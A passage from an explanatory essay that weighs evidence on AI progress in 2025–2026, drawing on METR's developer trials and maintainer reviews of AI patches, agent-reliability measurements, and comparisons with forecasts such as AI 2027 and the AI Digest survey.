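The later rise also doesn't show that models were improving quickly at freelance work during the 2025 dispute. Gemini 3 Pro, which set a record on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, completed only 1.25% of the projects, and GPT-5.2, released in December, matched the 2.5% from October. Anyone who judged AI by whether it could finish a client's project would have noticed almost no change that year, and these scores are too close to zero to show whether there was any.

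## Did the measured gains show up in working software development?

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test work that a model does alone. In July 2025, the month before GPT-5 came out, METR published a trial of people using AI in their own jobs. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish a task when they could use AI. Programming was one of the skills on which benchmark scores had risen fastest, so the result gave sceptics a strong reason to doubt that those scores meant much.

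### The July 2025 trial

METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had very high standards for accepting changes.

Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Because the tasks were defined before the coin flip, developers couldn't choose them to suit the tools, and METR could measure the time each one took. Counting lines of code would have been less reliable, because AI can write more lines without getting more done.

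On tasks that allowed AI, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and ran it with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that a reviewer asked for.

Before adjustment, tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that group. Adjusting for the developers' own forecasts of difficulty reduced the figure to 19%. METR (2026) reports a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. AI therefore probably didn't speed these developers up, but the true slowdown could have been very small.

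| Source of the estimate | Change in working time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that took two hours without AI, about the average in the trial, would take roughly 2 hours 23 minutes with it, while the developers would have guessed 1 hour 36 minutes. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, so their mistake was mainly about how AI affected their speed. If people can be this wrong about tools they have used for months, first impressions of GPT-5, good or bad, were also weak evidence.

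### Why were the developers slower?

Becker and colleagues looked for evidence on 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
- The projects were large and complicated.
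- The AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.
- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked.

The evidence went against six other explanations, including outdated models, an unfamiliar editor and cheating. It was unclear on the remaining ten. For example, some developers found work with AI less tiring, so they may have accepted a slower pace. The trial was too small to confirm any single explanation.

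Most of the five likely causes are specific to experts working on old, demanding projects. Becker and colleagues note that their result is compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The trial also can't show whether AI progress was slowing, because nobody had run the same experiment with 2024 models. Comparing it with different experiments is misleading. Becker and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment that found a 56% speed-up and a 2024 one that found 21%. The 2023 experiment asked people to write a very basic web server, which has little in common with maintaining a million lines of code. Treating these results and their own as a trend would suggest that AI helped programmers less every year as the models improved.

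### Code that passes the tests

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, yet developers who mostly used it or its predecessor became slower on tasks of roughly that length. METR's *Research Update* (2025), published five days after GPT-5's release, examined this discrepancy. METR tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. The tasks had taken the human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's time-horizon curve for the model predicts about 43% for tasks of that length, so by this standard the agent did about as well as its benchmark results implied.

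METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand. None was good enough to merge into the project without more work.

| Problem | Code that failed the tests (11) | Code that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

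The last four problems were about as common in code that passed as in code that failed. An automatic score therefore misses much of what these projects require. METR doubted that models scoring 70–75% on SWE-bench Verified could fully resolve 75% of real requests.

These flaws alone don't explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix a submission, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Since the whole task took 78 minutes by hand, letting the agent try first should have saved time unless prompting and checking took more than half an hour. But METR called its estimates very rough, and the staff who made them could compare the agent's code with the finished human version, which a developer in the middle of a task doesn't have.

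Four passing submissions are also too few to show that such code is almost never usable. Even if half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, there would be about a 6% chance that none of the four were.

### What the projects' own maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported a larger test with better-qualified reviewers. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, where they were maintainers. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and including GPT-5. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

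The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged, without knowing which patches came from AI. They accepted 68% of the human patches, so part of any rejection rate reflects taste and chance. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, models scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the automatic tests.

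Half is much better than the zero in the August study, but this test was easier. The human solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in that study, and METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. Some rejected patches were merely untidy, while others broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. GPT-5 wrote substantially worse code than Anthropic's models, which may have contributed to some programmers' disappointment. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat these results as the limit of what they could do.

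The five models came out over 15 months, so their scores give a rough idea of the pace of improvement. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5. This is weak evidence for the complaint that models were improving mainly on benchmarks, because the result depends on which models and projects are included. When METR kept only models that were the best available at their release, the gap shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

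The Entropic Thoughts post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. It leaves out one model at a time and predicts that model's merge rate from the other four. A flat line predicted best, with a typical error of 10 points, compared with 11 for a rising line. The post concludes that models had not become better at programming for over a year.

Five models are too few to support that conclusion. A sloping line has to extrapolate whenever the first or last model is left out, so this method favours flat lines when data are scarce. If each merge rate has a random error of about six points, which is realistic for 95 tasks, a flat line would still score better on average even if the true rate had risen by ten points from the first model to the last. The data are compatible with either a stall after early 2025 or steady improvement.

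Entropic Thoughts also reports that requiring a maintainer's approval cuts the 50% time horizon from 50 minutes to 8. That difference equals about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every seven months. But the gap would change the doubling time only if it grew or shrank as models improved.

### The second trial

In August 2025, METR began a new trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks, using newer tools such as Claude Code, an agent that can edit and run code by itself. METR published the results in February 2026:

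| Group | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Neither result from the second trial rules out the possibility that AI slowed developers slightly, but the change between the trials is somewhat clearer. For returning developers, the ratio of working time with AI to working time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 to 0.82. If the errors in the two trials are independent, the range for that fall is roughly 5% to 50%.

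But METR considers the new data an unreliable signal, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take the developer 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to 15 minutes each, so it reduces the total time by 30%. The trial would measure a reduction of only 19% if the developer withheld two of those four tasks from the trial, and no reduction if the developer withheld all four.

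METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged more people. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while waiting for one, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured, though it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The two trials therefore suggest that AI became more useful to these developers during 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a complete stall. The trials can't show how much of the change came from better models, better tools or more practice, and a single change over time can't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

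### Other measurements from 2026

METR (2026) then surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and students, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded. Speed can overstate value because people use AI for extra tasks they wouldn't otherwise have thought worth doing, such as building an interactive chart of their data.

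Respondents estimated a gain in value of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. The increase fits the direction of METR's trials, but respondents gave both figures in 2026, so the first depends on memory. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

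Company records show larger changes. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR (2026) calculated that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. A simple version of the calculation gives code and other work equal weight, so eight times as much code multiplies a researcher's total output by √8, or about 2.8.

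Lines of code can be a misleading measure of productivity. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, but took longer to finish. Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by having language models estimate how long a contributor's daily work would have taken without AI. The estimates rose between late 2025 and mid-2026, but Epoch considers them only suggestive because no comparable group worked without AI.

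### Did reliability improve more slowly than accuracy?

Becker and colleagues listed unreliable output among the likely causes of the slowdown they measured. An agent with a high average score can still be hard to work with if it fails unpredictably. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured reliability separately from average score for 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. It used GAIA, whose questions require web searches and work with files, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline.

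Their overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. A consistent agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task. A robust agent copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and failing tools. A predictable agent's stated confidence matches its results. They report safety separately so that averaging doesn't obscure rare but serious errors.

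Over two years, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Most models recovered well from technical failures, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. These results are stronger evidence for the sceptics' complaint than a single disappointing launch is, because they cover three companies and many releases.

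Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores of all 15 agents across both benchmarks. The table compares the least and most accurate.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

The contrast is partly due to the scale. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score and was already close to its maximum, so that third could hardly rise. The shortfall from a perfect reliability score fell by half, from 0.31 to 0.15, while the failure rate fell by a factor of four. By this comparison, reliability still improved less, but the difference is smaller than it first appears.

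The formula for consistent outcomes also treats repeated failure as reliable. If p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, the score for that task is (2p − 1)²:

| Successes in five attempts | Score for consistent outcomes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 1.00 |

An agent that improves from never solving a task to solving it three times out of five therefore loses almost all its points for consistency. The tracker's data show this dip. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistent outcomes, the five agents with accuracy near 50% scored between 0.55 and 0.73, and the most accurate scored 0.85. Consistency has thus improved slowly partly because agents pass through this dip as they become more accurate. A manager who wants to know which jobs to delegate may value predictable failure, but most users would prefer an agent that sometimes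 succeeds.

The predictability score has the opposite bias. An agent that always claims to be 100% sure gets a score equal to its accuracy, so the score can rise even if the agent gets no better at recognizing its limits. A separate measure is how often an agent was more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, where guessing would give 0.50. The most accurate agent scored 0.54 and the least accurate 0.57. Some other agents reached about 0.75, so the problem isn't universal, but this part of the complaint is well supported.

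The study provides little evidence about the summer of 2025, because only six of its 15 models came out that year and neither o3 nor GPT-5 was among them. Over longer periods, METR's 80% horizons had grown about as fast as its 50% horizons, although these horizons measure success across different tasks rather than across repeated attempts at the same task.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *New Paper*, their essay on the study, that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their early results continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

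## How did 2025 progress compare with what forecasters had expected?

Progress can be fast and still disappoint people, as it did Greenblatt of Redwood Research in August 2025, so falling short of a forecast isn't evidence of a slowdown. But comparing progress with forecasts does help show whether people had good reason to be disappointed with GPT-5. Forecasts written in advance are the best guide, because people's memories of what they expected tend to shift once they know the result.

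AI in 2025 was far ahead of forecasts from 2022. At the start of 2025, an unusually optimistic group of forecasters predicted year-end benchmark results about right but greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Only *AI 2027*, the boldest well-known scenario, had clearly predicted faster progress than occurred.

### Forecasts from 2022

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in AI or other fields, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how likely each group had thought the AI results that later occurred:

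| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Four unlikely results in the same direction suggest that the forecasters underestimated AI, whereas a single 2.3% event could have been bad luck. The four results aren't independent, though, because one mistaken belief about the pace of progress would explain them all.

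The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Most of these results are weak evidence about progress in the summer of 2025, however. GPT-4 had already scored 86% on MMLU in March 2023, so AI could have beaten the 2022 forecast for that test and then stalled. The Olympiad gold is the only one of the four results that clearly depended on progress in 2025. Expectations of a gold had also changed a lot by just before the contest, when traders put the chance at around 40%.

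### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest ran a survey in which people forecast where AI would be a year later. Epoch AI analysed the 421 responses. Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and they were not typical of the public or even of AI researchers. Nearly three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI thinks the group was probably more optimistic about near-term progress than almost anyone else, so progress that only matched the group's forecasts would still be fast by most people's standards.

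The respondents forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the actual gain divided by the gain that the median forecast implied.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 | Share of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
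| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |

On RE-Bench, the code that the AI starts with scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. Cybench consists of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

AI matched the median forecast on two benchmarks, beat it on two and fell short on one. Some of these outcomes are approximate. For example, the RE-Bench score comes from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and other models might have done better.

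Respondents underestimated Cybench scores partly because they expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny. They overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores partly because companies were known to optimise for that benchmark. Epoch AI found the SWE-bench shortfall puzzling. Across all its own tests, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so impossible problems alone probably don't explain why the record was only 81%. This also weakens the case that impossible problems caused the benchmark's near-plateau in mid-2025. Even if 13% of the problems were impossible, the odds of success would have grown more slowly from o3 to GPT-5 (about 14% a month) than from GPT-4o to o3 (about 19%).

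These are end-of-year results. Progress compared less well with the forecasts when GPT-5 launched on 7 August. OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, while the survey was open, with scores of 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified. If the best scores had risen in a straight line from there to the median forecasts, they would have been about 34% and 81% by GPT-5's launch. GPT-5 scored about 25% and 74.9%. Someone who shared the respondents' expectations therefore had reason to be disappointed that day, at least about mathematics and programming. By December, AI had caught up with the forecast on FrontierMath but not on SWE-bench Verified.

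People outside this group had expected much less. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026.

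### The miss on revenue

The AI Digest respondents made their largest error on money. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.)

Part of the error came from the survey giving respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure explains about 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew almost fivefold.

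Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, finished third in the survey but still made both kinds of error. In a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic about nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, where her forecast looked too low about a week after she submitted it, when o3 was announced. She predicted revenue of $17 billion. She first thought she had misread the question and forecast revenue for the whole year, which did come to about $17 billion. She then realised she had probably just multiplied the survey's starting figure by a growth rate, so misreading the question would not have changed her answer. The same growth rate applied to a starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion.

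Cotra notes that this is the reverse of the usual view that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's usefulness. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness because it also depends on prices, marketing and how quickly companies adopt new tools. Even so, the error in the revenue forecasts is hard to reconcile with the idea that models were improving only on tests.

Respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its models. They thought it likely that the ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy would rise from low to medium, and both did. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to high, but it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

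### How far behind *AI 2027* was reality?

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the *AI 2027* scenario in April, four months before GPT-5 came out. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were later, so they thought AGI would probably take longer than in the scenario.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project, the authors' organisation, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It gave each prediction a speed, with 100% meaning that reality had kept pace with the scenario and 50% meaning that it had moved half as fast. In simple cases, this amounts to

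speed ≈ time the change took in the scenario / time it took in reality

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, roughly 2.6 months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, so it moved at about 43% of the scenario's speed (2.6 / 6). An *AI 2027* co-author, replying to an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, put the official grade at 44%. The co-author also thought that valuations had caught up with the scenario a few months later, so a single indicator can change quickly.

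Combined progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's speed, so the nine months from April through December 2025 covered just under six months of the scenario. That left actual progress about three months behind.

The indicators differed widely:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score AI Futures Project counted was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
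- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule, except perhaps for the largest training run. AI Futures Project's best guess was that nobody had done a substantially larger one than GPT-4.5's.
- The 80% time horizon was on schedule only by the corrected version of the scenario's curve.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. *Second Thoughts* treated this as the most important part of the forecast, but the number is misleading. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario before METR published its trial in which AI slowed programmers down, and they later decided they had overestimated how useful AI was in early 2025. If, for example, they had thought that AI made research 20% faster in April and would make it 40% faster by December, but the true figures were 0%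 and 20%, the speedup would have grown as much as they predicted. Measured from their original April estimate, however, it would not have grown. AI Futures Project acknowledged in a comment that this arguably made the grade too harsh.

The 65% figure also depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, which is an input to AI progress rather than a measure of ability, so AI Futures Project averaged within categories first. This gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

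When AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, it estimated that progress was moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace and used 75% as its working figure. The new grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the badly missed one for SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the result isn't clear evidence that progress had sped up.

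The forecasters' other predictions give better evidence of a change. During 2025, they had moved their expected dates for powerful AI later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved the dates earlier again, because AI agents had improved at programming faster than the forecasters expected over the previous three to five months. That period began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5, after the dispute over GPT-5 had died down.

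By November 2026, one important indicator was ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), using METR's study of Anthropic, that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario reached five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. The calculation relies on uncertain estimates from one company, but it suggests that "slower than *AI 2027*" is a safer description of 2025 than of late 2026.

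Others think reality was still far behind the scenario. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the scenario with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of real research tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The scenario's task lengths were more than 110 times as long as either company's. Most of that gap comes from the difference between real work and benchmark tasks, since time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were already 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The scenario's task lengths were only about three times as long as those benchmark extrapolations, which on this comparison were a poor guide to work inside the companies.

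### Forecasts made during the dispute

In August 2025, after talk of a slowdown had begun, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, joined a forecasting panel. He predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. GPT-5 had already scored about 25%, so even this relatively optimistic forecast implied a gain of only about seven points in almost 17 months. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

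Progress also beat forecasts on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Todd predicted a top score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but the best model reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached it in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

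Todd attributes the low forecasts partly to uncertainty about which trend to extend. In early 2025, it wasn't clear whether progress would continue at its faster pace since 2024 or return to its older rate, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Todd also paid too little attention to how slowly scores move when they are near zero.
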